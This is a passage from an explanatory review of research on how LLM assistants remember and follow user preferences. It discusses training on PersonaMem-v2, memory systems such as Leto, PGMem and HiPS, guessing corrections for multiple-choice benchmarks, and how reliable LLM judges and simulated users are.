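Training a model to copy good answers requires someone to supply them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and is rewarded for the ones that work. Jiang and colleagues used this method on PersonaMem-v2 to train Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

For each training question, the model reasons and answers eight times. On multiple-choice questions, which make up 80% of the training, the reward depends on picking the right option. On free answers, three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge whether the reply reflects the preference on record. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each reward r with the others in its group:

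advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of the eight answers are right. The mean is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the lines of reasoning that led to right answers more probable and the others less so, without indicating which email or translation held the hint.

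After ordinary fine-tuning and about 500 steps of reinforcement learning, the small model scored 53.8% on multiple choice and 56.0% on free answers, about 8 and 10 points more than GPT-5-Chat. The best untrained model scored 48% on multiple choice, only about six points behind the trained model. After correction for guessing, the trained model gets about 38% of the multiple-choice questions right, so it still fails most of them.

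Training on multiple choice or free answers carried over poorly to the other task, even though both draw on the same kind of conversations. A model trained only on multiple choice did 13.1% worse on free answers than the model trained on both, so a gain on multiple choice is poor evidence that the replies users read have improved. A model trained only on free answers did 18.2% worse on multiple choice than the model trained on both, and 3.7% worse even on free answers. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the judges' verdicts are too unstable to train on alone.

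The team also trained a version that never sees the whole history when it answers. It reads the history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and, after each chunk, rewrites a set of notes that can't exceed 2,048 tokens:

Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

Here f is the model, Cᵢ is the current chunk and M is the notes. The model takes notes before it receives the question, so it has to predict what will matter later, and it then answers from the final notes alone. The reward comes only after the final answer and applies to every note-taking step before it. One published extract records that the user enjoys photography in shaded city parks in spring and avoids grassy areas because of a mild pollen allergy. Users can read and correct such notes.

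This version scored 55.2% on multiple choice and 60.7% on free answers. It beat the full-history version by 1.4 points on multiple choice, which could be chance, and by 4.7 points on free answers, which is probably a real difference.

Jiang and colleagues say that the notes make the model 16 times more efficient, because it answers from 2,000 tokens instead of 32,000. That figure leaves out the tokens the model reads while taking the notes. It has to read all 32,000 tokens once and reread its notes along the way, for a total of about 46,000 input tokens before the first question. For a single question, using notes takes more input tokens than reading the history directly. For two questions it takes fewer, and for ten it takes about a fifth as many. The saving approaches a factor of 16 only when a user asks very many questions between updates.

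Jiang and colleagues conclude that reasoning, not the length of the history, limits performance, partly because shortening the history did not help the untrained models. But the conversations they cut were about programming and mathematics, which are easy to tell apart from a user's personal life. In RealPref, longer histories lowered the stronger models' scores. It seems safer to conclude that length matters little when the extra material is plainly irrelevant.

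The main reason to doubt that the trained models' gains carry over is that GPT-5 wrote and filtered both the 18,000 training questions and the 5,000 test questions in a single process. The two sets use different personas, so the model can't have memorised the test users. But the sets share the same kinds of task and ways of hiding a hint, and in both, GPT-5 determined what counts as a personalised reply. Training on thousands of similar questions may also have taught the model to pick the right option from cues that GPT-5's filter for guessable questions missed. Jiang and colleagues report no tests on benchmarks built by other groups, so their results can't show how much of the gain is specific to PersonaMem-v2.

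Another problem with the free-form results is that GPT-5-Chat both supplied the rewards in training and graded the test. This can't explain all of the trained model's lead over GPT-5-Chat, because the lead was nearly as large on multiple choice, which needs no judge.

### What memory systems store

Memory systems differ in what they keep, how they revise it and when they show it to the model. The simplest design keeps one profile of the user. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, PersonalAgent, built on Qwen3-4B. Its profile has 11 main categories and more than 300 subcategories. The model reads the conversation one turn at a time, along with what it has inferred so far, and adds any new preference to the profile. In training, a judge rewards entries that are complete,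 informative, consistent and not made up.

Unrelated conversation between the preference and the question lowered PersonalAgent's score on PrefEval by 6%, compared with 13% for retrieval and 20% for methods that rely on reasoning. PersonalAgent's drop was smaller largely because unrelated turns add little to its profile, so the model has almost the same material to use when the question comes. PersonalAgent can still lose points if it overwrites a profile entry or adds a wrong one.

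PersonalAgent can also ask the user for more information if nothing in the profile is relevant to the request. PrefEval counts such replies as failures, so a good PrefEval score doesn't measure this ability.

A short profile leaves things out, so the Leto system (Chen and Paracha, 2026) also keeps every conversation. It extracts individual facts and links each one to the messages it came from, so that the model has access to the user's own wording. When a new fact replaces an outdated one, Leto keeps the old one. Between conversations, it rewrites a short profile of the user's lasting preferences, which it gives the model whatever the next request is about.

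Chen and Paracha ran PrefEval with ten turns of filler and had the assistant write free-form answers. The full-history run used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| What the assistant received | Preference-following accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the earlier conversation | 1.4% |
| The full history | 3.3% |
| Passages found by retrieval | 13.1% |
| Memory from Hindsight, the best rival system | 44.2% |
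| Memory from Leto | 60.5% |

The assistant scored 1.4% in a blind test, so luck explains almost none of Leto's score. The full-history result looks worse against that baseline, because the whole conversation added only about two points.

Chen and Paracha then measured how often each memory system supplied the preference to the assistant, and how often the assistant followed it when it was supplied. They counted a preference as supplied if at least 40% of its content words appeared in the material the assistant received. Leto supplied the preference in 84% of cases, and the assistant followed it in 64% of those. The other memory systems supplied it in 12% to 69% of cases, and the assistant followed it in 32% to 56% of those.

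Multiplying 84% by 64% gives only 54%, so the remaining 6.7 points of Leto's score must come from cases where the word count found no preference. In some of those cases, Leto had probably paraphrased the preference. The split is approximate, but it shows that where a preference appears makes a big difference. A preference in the full history was almost never used, even though it was always available, whereas one in a short profile works much like a reminder.

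This may also explain why retrieval did so badly here, although it had raised most models above 80% in the original PrefEval experiments. Zhao and colleagues' retrieval prompt included a reminder. If Chen and Paracha's did not, the reminder may account for much of retrieval's earlier success.

Profiles have trouble with preferences that change. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PGMem*, give the example of a user who likes lively pubs, then stops drinking, and later says that a visit to a pub made this harder. A search for places to go out could bring back the old remark about pubs. PGMem stores events and preferences as points in a graph and labels the links between them. One event can support a preference or contradict it, and a newer preference can replace an older one. The system finds the points most similar to the question, follows the links, and ranks each point partly by its validity:

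validity = (S + α) / (S + C + 2α)

S is the number of points that support it, C is the number that count against it, and α is a small constant that keeps the score near one half when there is little evidence. With α set to 1, two supporting points and none against give 0.75, while one supporting point and two against give 0.4.

Choi and colleagues did no training and used very small models. With Qwen3-1.7B, PGMem scored 2.21 out of 4 on a version of PrefEval that mixes sessions from several personas, and the next best system scored 1.39. It is unclear what produced this lead of 0.82, since removing the links between points lowered the score by about 0.01 and removing all the stored preferences lowered it by 0.19. The links mattered more on PersonaMem's 128,000-token histories, where removing them lowered the score by 2.8 percentage points, probably because users in PersonaMem change their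 minds.

### Gains on benchmarks built by others

PGMem, Leto and PersonalAgent all outperformed the methods they were compared with on PrefEval, a benchmark that none of these teams built. For PersonalAgent, this tests transfer because it was trained on a different dataset, ALOE. It scored 78.8% on PrefEval's aside form, against 74.0% for the next best method. But ordinary fine-tuning on ALOE raised the same model from 61.9% to 72.1%, so more than half of the gain was possible without the profile or reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues present these scores as accuracy in inferring preferences, so they aren't comparable with PrefEval's free-answer scores.

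Han and colleagues provide the broadest test. They trained a memory system called HiPS on just 423 questions from PersonaMem. HiPS takes notes chunk by chunk, following written rules for what to do under particular conditions. During training, a language model compares the best and worst attempts, then confirms, revises or adds rules. All users share one set of rules, and users for whom the shared rules work unusually well or badly also get personal ones. A personal rule about recording financial details raised the score for a user interested in finance by 18.6 points, but extra rules lowered the score for a marketing specialist by 3.3 points.

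The table gives accuracy in percent, except for PersonaBench, which uses an F1 score:

| Benchmark | Retrieval | Best other memory system | HiPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem, 32,000 tokens | 52.4 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| PrefEval, stated preferences | 47.4 | 82.6 | 89.2 |
| PrefEval, implicit preferences | 32.4 | 68.4 | 69.4 |
| PERMA, one domain | 51.6 | 62.8 | 67.0 |
| PERMA, several domains | 36.8 | 55.5 | 56.6 |
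| PersonaBench, no added noise | 32.2 | 31.2 | 32.3 |

The PrefEval scores come from the four-option task, where guessing would score 25%. Qwen2.5-7B with the full history scored 25.9% on implicit preferences, about the same as guessing. HiPS scored 69.4%, which is about 59% after correcting for guessing.

The advantage over retrieval carries over very well to PrefEval and fairly well to PERMA, but it disappears on PersonaBench, which asks short questions about six users' conversations and purchases. The main difficulty there may be finding the right document. The lead over other memory systems is less certain. It is one point on PrefEval's implicit preferences, which is within sampling error, and on PersonaMem only 166 questions remained for testing.

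*PERMA* (2026) tests whether a system can combine preferences from many sessions. It is independent of Leto but not fully independent of HiPS, because Shuochen Liu is listed as an author on both the PERMA and HiPS papers. Leto led its best rival by 16.3 points on PrefEval, but by only 3.1 points in task completion on PERMA, averaged over single-domain and multi-domain tasks. Several rivals completed more of the single-domain tasks than Leto did.

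A good score on a method's home benchmark can also hide a failure on another. When Han and colleagues stopped HiPS from moving rules between the shared and personal sets, its PersonaMem score fell only from 73.5% to 71.1%, but its score on PERMA's single-domain tasks fell from 67.0% to 45.4%, well below plain retrieval.

The written rules did carry over to other models. Han and colleagues developed them using GPT-4o-mini. Without any additional training, GPT-5 scored 71.5% on PersonaMem with these rules, compared with 63.7% with retrieval.

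Scores from different papers are a poor guide to which memory system is best. One system, A-MEM, scored 45.3% on PersonaMem when Choi and colleagues ran it, 55.4% when Han and colleagues did, and 65.3% in *All-in-One Memory* (2026). Different underlying models probably explain part of the spread. In each of these papers, the team that ran the comparison had built the winning system and also set up the competing ones.

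*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) introduces a benchmark instead of a memory system, and its results are less encouraging. It tests preferences about how the assistant should help, such as not asking the user to confirm every step. Across four simulated users, the retrieval-based memory systems did no better than having no memory. A system that kept notes in files did better, but it also applied preferences in the wrong situations. Even when the memory held the right preference, the model often kept to its usual way of interacting.

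## How much of a score can be earned by matching surface cues?

Many of the gains from training and memory systems were measured on four-option tests, where a model can sometimes choose correctly without using anything the user said. One option may look unlike the rest, or the model may guess from what similar users usually want. In tests with free answers, a model may find the user's remark only because it shares words with the question. The model does use the remark in that case, but its score is weak evidence of how it would do if the wording were different.

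### The odd option out

Guo and colleagues ran a blind test of RealPref's questions, in which they gave the model the question and the options but none of the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 56.3% of the four-option items correctly, compared with 25% expected by chance, and 54.6% of the true-or-false items, compared with 50%.

The item about the user who finds gym routines monotonous shows how this can happen. She asks for ways to stay active in her free time, and the options are:

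- joining local dance events and trying different styles whenever she feels like it
- taking group fitness classes at a nearby gym several nights a week
- following a structured home workout programme with daily routines
- planning a weightlifting schedule and sticking to it

Three of the options involve keeping to a routine and one, the dancing, doesn't. A model given no information about the user can still infer from this that the preference being tested is probably about routine, and pick the dancing.

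Guo and colleagues consider this unavoidable when the user dislikes one thing and accepts anything else, because every wrong option then has to contain the disliked thing. But the pattern also appears when the user prefers one thing to another. In the item about lodgings in Japan, three options are modern and only the ryokan is traditional. The instructions for GPT-4.1, which wrote the items, required four reasonable options and a right answer that common sense could not identify, but the blind score shows that the items often did not meet these requirements.

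In a true-or-false question, the model sees only one option and can't compare it with others. Each item appears once with the right option and once with a wrong one, so a model that always says yes scores 50%. Gemini scored 54.6%, which means it said yes about nine percentage points more often to the right options than to the wrong ones. Some right options are therefore slightly more appealing on their own, but most of the advantage in the four-option test seems to come from seeing the options side by side.

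Test designers could also keep the four options and change the users. The question about Japan could go to one user who prefers traditional inns, one who wants smart technology in the room, one who likes capsule hotels and one who insists on a fitness centre. Without the conversation, a model could not tell these users apart, so it would average 25% across them even if the ryokan stood out from the other options. RealPref instead has a new set of options for each preference.

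### Correcting a score for blind guessing

The blind score can replace chance in the correction for guessing. If a is the model's score with the conversation and b is its blind score, the share of preferences it knows is

k = (a − b) / (1 − b).

Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option questions. If it guesses at random when it doesn't know the user's preference, it gets 25% of those questions right, so it knows (0.80 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 73%, of the preferences. If it gets 56.3% of them right by matching surface cues, it knows (0.80 − 0.563)/(1 − 0.563), or 54%. The gap is larger at lower scores. A score of 60% would mean that the model knows 47% of the preferences if it otherwise guesses at random, but only 8% if it matches surface cues.

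RealPref's results allow a small check of this correction. When Gemini saw the hint immediately before the question, it answered the same items in both formats, so k should come out about the same for each. All figures are percentages:

| Type of hint | Format | Score | k, with b at chance | k, with the blind score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative remark | Four options | 97.2 | 96.3 | 93.6 |
| Figurative remark | True or false | 96.9 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
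| Experience | Four options | 95.9 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Experience | True or false | 95.2 | 90.4 | 89.4 |

When b is set to chance, the two formats differ by 2.5 points for figurative remarks and 4.1 for experiences. When b is set to the blind score, the gaps shrink to 0.4 and 1.2. This supports the correction only modestly, because scores this close to 100% can't differ much between formats.

The correction also lowers the estimates from RealPref's true-or-false results on histories of 37,000 tokens. GPT-5 mini's score of 81.5% now corresponds to 59% of preferences known instead of 63%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 67.9% to 29% instead of 36%. Both corrections use Gemini's blind score, but other models may be better or worse at picking the likely answer, so each needs its own blind run.

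### When the correction misleads

The formula assumes that a model either gets the answer from the conversation or guesses as if it had not seen the conversation. It also assumes that the model is equally likely to get the answer from the conversation whether or not the item is easy to guess.

The estimate can depend heavily on the second assumption. In a hypothetical test, half the items have giveaway options and a blind score of 87.6%, and the other half are at chance. The average blind score is then 56.3%, the same as RealPref's. For a model that scores 80%, the formula gives a k of 54%. But if the model knows only preferences in the half without giveaways, the true figure is 32%. If it knows every preference in the giveaway half, the true figure is 73%. Reporting the score separately for items that blind models usually get wrong would remove most of this uncertainty.

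The first assumption fails when the conversation makes wrong options attractive. This seems to have happened in PersonaMem, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 9% on acknowledging the latest preference. With a blind score near 25%, the formula would give a negative k, which is impossible for a share of preferences known.

Removing the easy items can cause an error in the other direction. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard PersonaMem-v2 questions that a model could answer without the history. The filter may also discard questions that GPT-5 guessed correctly by luck, leaving ones on which its unaided guess tends to be wrong. For GPT-5 and its close relatives, b may therefore be below 25%. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6% on the four-option questions, which gives a k of 27% if b is at chance and 46% if b is zero. Determining where k lies in that range would require a new blind run on the finished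 questions.

### Does PrefEval have the same problem?

PrefEval's four-option questions have the same structure that causes problems in RealPref. One option fits the user's preference and the other three conflict with it, so a model that sees one silicone-free makeup primer among four can guess that the preference is about silicone.

Zhao and colleagues report no blind score for these options, and the blind runs they used to choose the items produced free answers.

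The published scores still limit how much guessing could contribute. If a model guesses as it would blind whenever it doesn't use the preference, its score can't fall below its blind score, b. Claude 3 Sonnet's lowest zero-shot score on stated preferences was 48%, at about 54,000 tokens, so b can be at most 48% for that model. Its 74% at 3,000 tokens then means that it used between 50% and 65% of the preferences. It used far fewer when it wrote its own answers, scoring 13%, so guessing can't account for the whole gap between the two tasks.

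On PrefEval's implicit preferences, two small models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3 8B scored 27% in the figures that *PREF* cites, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 25.9% when Han and colleagues gave it the full history. If they could identify the right option from surface cues, they should have scored well above chance, so PrefEval's options are probably harder to guess than RealPref's, at least for small models from 2024.

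A long history could also distract a model so much that it misses even an obvious odd one out, and then these limits would be too low. Testing the model on the options without any history would show whether they are, and would take little compute because the prompts would contain no filler.

### What the correlation between the two tasks leaves open

One counterargument is that free-answer tasks have no options to compare, and that scores on PrefEval's two tasks correlate at 0.73 anyway. That figure covers six models, five prompting methods and 12 conversation lengths, with each data point averaged over 20 topics.

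A high correlation between multiple-choice scores and what a model knows can't rule out guessing, because a constant rate of correct guesses doesn't lower it. Suppose a model knows 10%, 50% and 90% of the preferences under three conditions. If it guesses correctly on 25% of the preferences it doesn't know, it scores 33%, 63% and 93%. If it guesses correctly on 56.3% of them, it scores 61%, 78% and 96%. Both sets of scores correlate perfectly with what the model knows, even though in the second set it scores 61% where it knows only 10% of the preferences.

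The correlation of 0.73 also comes partly from the range of conditions. Multiple choice and free answers both get easier with a reminder and harder with a hundred thousand tokens of filler, so their scores would rise and fall together even if the two tasks ranked models differently under any one condition. With stated preferences, 3,000 tokens and no reminder, for example, Claude 3 Sonnet was the best of the six models on multiple choice by 15 points but fourth on free answers. A developer choosing between assistants would want to know how they rank under the same condition, and the correlation is little guide to that.

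The correlation also doesn't show that a model passes the same items in both tasks, because each point averages about 1,000 items. A model could pick the silicone-free primer from the list but recommend a silicone one in its own words, and do the reverse on another item. The squared correlation is 0.53, so a straight-line relation with scores on one task accounts for only about half the variation in scores on the other.

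Free answers are still the better evidence about guessing, as the 1.4% score in Chen and Paracha's blind test of PrefEval's free-answer task suggests. But a blind test can't detect whether a model relies on shared wording, because it withholds the conversation that contains that wording.

### Cues that share words with the question

The similarity search used for retrieval makes this dependence easy to see. In both RealPref and PrefEval, a version of the embedding model SimCSE supplies the lists of numbers for the question and the earlier exchanges. A common measure of how close two lists are is the cosine of the angle between them:

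similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u is the list for the question and v is the list for an exchange. The result is near 1 when the two texts are similar in subject and wording. This procedure does not check whether an exchange should change the answer.

In RealPref's gym item, shared wording could even lead the search to the wrong session. The test question asks for ways "to stay active in my free time". In the experience version, that wording is closer to the first session, where the user wants to start a fitness routine, than to her later story about the flash mob. But the first session comes from before she had settled on dancing, so a model that relied on it alone might well suggest a varied gym programme. This may help explain why Qwen3-235B did better on experiences with Mem0's notes than with passages found by search.

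PrefEval offers a test on more items. Its choice form opens with a request on much the same subject as the test question, such as lunch options near the office before a question about restaurants in Rome. Its aside form hides half a sentence about gluten in a message about a bookshop visit. The list of numbers for that exchange has to represent everything in it, and most of it is about books. Search should therefore find the choice form more easily. With 70 turns of filler, accuracy with retrieval was, in percent:

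| Model | Stated | Choice | Aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.7 | 79.6 | 65.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.0 | 71.4 | 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.0 | 60.9 | 64.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.5 | 53.0 | 58.7 |

The Claude models follow the prediction. Claude 3 Haiku scored 25 points higher on the choice form than on the aside form, and higher even than on plain statements. The two Mistral models scored lowest on the choice form. The search uses the same embedding model whichever model answers, so it can't easily explain the reversal. The Mistral models seem to have had more trouble interpreting the user's choice once the passage was retrieved.

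The search may also return only part of the evidence. In the choice form, the assistant lists the options in one exchange and the user picks from them in the next. The first exchange resembles the test question more closely, so the search may return it alone. The highlighted text then shows four lunch places but not the user's choice, which the model has to find in the full conversation.

### Learning what a preference sounds like

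It is harder to tell whether a language model reading the whole history also depends on wording. Zhao and colleagues' training experiment gives some indication. They trained Mistral 7B only on preferences that the user had stated outright, then tested it on the other two forms with five turns of filler and no reminder. Accuracy before and after training was:

| Topic | Aside form | Choice form |
|---|---|---|
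| Restaurants | 1.8% → 55.4% | 3.6% → 14.3% |
| Hotels | 14.8% → 74.1% | 11.1% → 51.9% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training made the model better at inferring preferences. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to spot sentences in which people say what they want or avoid. The aside form contains such a sentence but the choice form often doesn't, which would explain why restaurant scores rose 54 points on the aside form and only 11 on the choice form.

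The model may have learned to look for statements, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the choice form gained 41 points on hotels. It may also have learned to make more use of earlier exchanges on the same subject. The experiment covers a little over 100 preferences and one small model, so it can't separate the two effects. It does show that a model can make a large gain on preferences the user states without making a similar one on preferences the user shows only through behaviour.

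Tests that keep the cue and the question far apart in meaning, as *Locomo-Plus* does, better measure how models perform without shared wording. But a model may also score low on them because it has trouble interpreting the cue after finding it. A cleaner experiment would reword the cue to share fewer words with the question, while keeping the cue's meaning, the preference and the question the same. If the score fell, the model would have been relying on the original wording.

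### Guessing from the type of person

A model can also infer from the conversation what sort of person the user is and guess their preferences from that. Jiang and colleagues' filter for PersonaMem-v2 doesn't prevent this, because the model needs some of the history to make that inference. For example, an email about lesson plans may show that the user is a teacher, and the model may then guess what teachers generally like without noticing the hint about what this teacher prefers.

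PersonaMem-v2's results suggest that models do this, and the formula gives a rough estimate of how large the effect is. Models scored 48.9% on typical preferences, 41.6% on neutral ones and 33.0% on untypical ones. If these are four-option scores and guesses on neutral preferences are right 25% of the time, the models know about 22% of the neutral preferences. If they know the same share of the other two types, their guesses are right about 34% of the time on typical preferences and 14% on untypical ones.

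The gain for typical users and the loss for untypical ones nearly cancel out, so a balanced benchmark can give a fair average while hiding both. In a test with only typical preferences, the same models would score 48.9%, and the usual correction for chance would give an estimate that they recalled 32% of the preferences. In a test with only untypical ones, the estimate would be 11%. RealPref may be affected, because Guo and colleagues asked for preferences that were related to each user's persona as well as hard to predict by common sense. Their blind test removes the whole conversation, including everything the user said about their life, so it can't measure how much that information helps.

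The calculation assumes that models detect hints equally often for all three types of preference. They may instead detect a surprising hint but give it too little weight. For example, if a teetotal user asks for help with a wine-tasting invitation, an assistant could reasonably suppose that the invitation is for somebody else.

Relying partly on what is typical is also defensible when the hint is weak. Suppose 80% of people like the user prefer quiet hotels, and the user makes a remark that is twice as likely to come from someone who prefers lively ones. The odds that this user prefers lively hotels are then (0.2/0.8) × 2 = 0.5, a probability of one third, so a quiet hotel is still the better guess. If the remark were 50 times as likely to come from someone who prefers lively hotels, the probability would be 93%, and recommending a quiet one would mean ignoring what the user said. An assistant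 that reasons well from a weak hint can therefore still fail the users who differ most from their group.

To measure how much of a model's score comes from this kind of guessing, researchers could delete only the passage that reveals the preference and keep the rest of the history, including the user's job, family and plans. Any score above the model's blind score would then come from general information about the user. The further gain from restoring the passage would come from what the user revealed about the preference itself.

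## How far do the scores reflect what real users want?

Even with all guessing removed, a score would only measure how often the grader accepted a model's answers. In most of these benchmarks, one language model writes the user's side of the conversation and another grades the reply. Real people are involved mainly when researchers check samples of the data and the grades by hand, so any claim that the scores reflect what real users want depends heavily on how much those checks can show.

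### What small checks of a judge can support

Zhao and colleagues found about ten mistakes in 200 evaluations by PrefEval's judge, an error rate of 5%. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. The judge is accurate enough for readers to trust a jump in score from 13% to 99%, but not to rank a model that scores 7% against one that scores 10%.

The overall error rate also doesn't show whether the judge tends to pass bad replies or fail good ones. If it wrongly passes 5% of the replies that violate a preference, a model that never followed any preference would score 5%, and much of what the 2024 models scored in long conversations could be grading error. If it mostly fails good replies instead, low scores are barely affected but high scores are too low. The judge also makes four checks on each reply. If the 5% is the error rate per check, up to 19%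 of replies could contain a mistake (1 − 0.95⁴), though not every mistake would change the result.

For RealPref, Guo and colleagues had two people independently score the same 20 answers with the judge's five-point rubric. They report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

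The two graders reached a kappa of 0.77, where 0 means they agree no more often than chance and 1 means they always agree. If both used all five scores equally often, they would match by chance 20% of the time, and a kappa of 0.77 would mean they gave the same score to about 82% of the answers. With only 20 answers, the true kappa could be as low as 0.56 or as high as 0.98.

Human raters scored 100 answers in total. Their scores correlated with those of the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.88 for awareness, 0.89 for alignment and 0.85 for quality. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 2,000 answers, and its scores correlated with the judge's at between 0.82 and 0.89. A hundred answers are enough to show that the judge and the human raters broadly agree. But correlation ignores any constant difference, so a judge that gave every answer one point more than the raters did would still correlate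 perfectly with them. The sample is also too small to show whether the judge scores one model more generously than another, which would distort a ranking.

The human graders were graduate students who contributed to the project, so their agreement with the judge shows that the judge applies the rubric much as the project team does. Neither this agreement nor a larger sample of the same kind can show whether the rubric describes what users want.

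### Should a good answer mention the preference?

A New Orleans itinerary that leaves out jazz clubs without mentioning the user's preference passes in PrefEval but scores poorly on RealPref's awareness scale, where any score of 2 or higher requires a mention. Guo and colleagues assume that a model aware of a preference will mention it.

At least one of RealPref's results is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues used only awareness scores to measure the advantage of Mem0's notes over retrieved passages. The notes may have helped Qwen3-235B give better advice, or may just have made it more likely to state the preference.

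A reply earns the top score for awareness if it is "consistently centered on the preference". One model answer from Guo and colleagues is for a user who prefers small guesthouses, partly as a way to meet local tennis players. It opens by restating this preference, then recommends guesthouses in Barcelona and returns repeatedly to tennis, with advice on courts, hitting partners and nearby clubs. A keen player might welcome this, but someone who mentioned tennis once, months ago, might find it a little excessive.

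Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, count some of the same habits as errors. Their benchmark, RPEval, penalises replies that restate a preference needlessly, or that offer only what matches the preference when general suggestions would also have been suitable. A reply could therefore earn full marks on RealPref and lose marks on RPEval. Both teams report good agreement between their judge and human graders, so agreement can't show which rubric is closer to what users want.

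### When the judge must decide what applies

In PrefEval and RealPref, the judge receives the user's preference along with the reply, so it doesn't have to infer from the conversation what the user wants or whether an old remark still counts. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests judges without giving them the preference. It has 403 scenarios, each with one appropriate answer and one that contains a planted error. The judge reads the history, the request and one answer, then classifies the answer as using what is known about the user correctly, using too little of it, or using something that should not apply.

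On the scenarios that people also judged, people recognised 94.4% of the answers that made too little use of the history, while the best model recognised 63.9%. Those percentages are consistent with 34 and 23 out of 36 answers, so the size of the gap is imprecise, but it is too large to be explained by chance. The model judges often noticed a problem but mistook it for the opposite one, labelling 26.6% of these answers as using information that should not apply. Marking the relevant turns in the history helped only slightly.

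PrefEval's judge is given the preference, and it would not matter there whether the judge called an error too much or too little personalisation, so these results don't mean that the judge misses a third of violations. They cast more doubt on benchmarks that leave the judge to decide whether a preference belongs in the answer. People also find that decision difficult. The two human annotators gave the same label to 83.5% of 200 answers, for a kappa of 0.72.

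### Users written by language models

The simulated user raises a similar problem. *PersonaLens* (2025), a benchmark with 1,500 user profiles, uses Claude 3 Sonnet to play the user and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the assistant. Three of the assistants tested are also Claude models. If models from one company phrase things in similar ways, a Claude assistant might interpret a simulated Claude user more accurately than it would a person, and a Claude judge might score its replies more favourably. The size of any such effect is unknown.

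Guo and colleagues tried to measure how believable their simulated users are. They took 100 preferences with their conversations from RealPref and 100 from PrefEval, and paired them at random. All the RealPref conversations were of implicit types, and all the PrefEval ones were persona-driven. People who had not seen RealPref, and were not told which benchmark each conversation came from, picked the more consistent and plausible conversation in each pair. RealPref won 69% of the comparisons, lost 13% and tied in 18%.

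RealPref's conversations are clearly more plausible than PrefEval's, but both sets are synthetic, so even RealPref's could be unlike anything a real user writes. In RealPref's example of figurative language, a user who dislikes gyms tells her assistant that "Life's too short not to move with the rhythm, right?", which few people would say to a chatbot. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that newer models gave them an inherent advantage over PrefEval, and that synthetic users may not capture how complex and unpredictable people are. They describe RealPref as a controlled diagnostic test, not a complete simulation of user behaviour.

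### How long are real conversations?

Guo and colleagues also cite figures from WildChat, a 2024 collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. These average about 2.5 turns. About 41% have more than one turn, and only 3.7% have more than ten. PrefEval's 10-turn condition, in which the 2024 models already did badly, is therefore longer than about 96% of these conversations, and its 300-turn condition has almost no counterpart in ordinary use.

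Long test histories may still reflect real use, because assistants now have memory, which joins many short chats into one long history. At 2.5 turns per chat, ten turns of filler equal four chats, and 300 turns equal 120 chats, or about four months of use at one chat a day. RealPref's histories follow this pattern. The sessions that reveal a preference have two to four turns, and most of the filler comes in sessions of one or two turns.

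The reply is good if the assistant can read the earlier chats word for word. According to *BenchPreS*, however, a widely adopted design puts stored memories as text at the start of each new conversation. The benchmark's test prompt follows a template that OpenAI used in September 2025, in which the memories are statements inferred from past chats. For users of such a system, whether the system saved a remark matters more than whether the model can find it 100,000 tokens back. PrefEval's long-context scores may therefore understate how well the system honours preferences it saved and overstate how well it honours those it didn't.

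### Tests built from real chats

Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built *AlpsBench* from 2,500 real WildChat dialogues instead of simulated histories. They chose long dialogues, of 6 to 249 turns, and kept only users who had implied at least one thing about themselves. DeepSeek-V3.2 listed what each dialogue reveals about its user, and human annotators corrected the lists. GPT-5.2 then wrote the test questions and reference answers, which annotators also checked.

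In the implicit-preference part of the test, the assistant reads the history and answers a new question. Xiao and colleagues report two scores, one for general and one for interactive preference following. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75% and 71% respectively, GPT-5.2 70% and 77%, GPT-4.1-mini 50% and 52%, and Llama 4 Maverick 18% and 31%. These scores aren't comparable with PrefEval's, because the questions and the judge are different. The judge was DeepSeek-V3.2, which was also one of the models tested. It agreed with human experts in 83% of cases on tasks of this kind.

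AlpsBench also tests whether models can list what a dialogue reveals about the user. GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of what users had said directly and 0.3% of what they had only implied. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 54% and 47%. Xiao and colleagues argue that synthetic dialogues are too explicit and so make this task look easier than it is. GPT-4.1-mini's near-total failure on implied information fits that argument, though a direct test would need to compare matched real and synthetic cues for the same preferences.

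Real chats also contain things that designers of simulated users tend to leave out, such as role-play. A middle-aged professional who once pretended to be a student does not want a student's details in their CV. On items like this, GPT-4.1-mini distinguished fiction from fact only 26% of the time. All seven memory systems that Xiao and colleagues built on the same model did worse, and the best scored 22%. One of them, EverMemOS, raised the model's general preference-following score from 50% to 79% but lowered its role-play score to 17%.

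AlpsBench uses dialogues from real users, but those users never asked the test questions or saw the answers, so annotators had to infer what the users would have wanted. The group chats in *One Assistant, Many Memories* are also real, but few of its memories are preferences.

### Preferences used where they don't belong

A user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat would not want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. *BenchPreS* tests for this by having models write to other people on the user's behalf. It has ten invented users, each with five preferences about things like tone, format and nicknames, and 39 writing tasks with recipients such as landlords, doctors and tax officials. Pairing every preference with every task gives 1,950 decisions about whether a preference belongs in a message.

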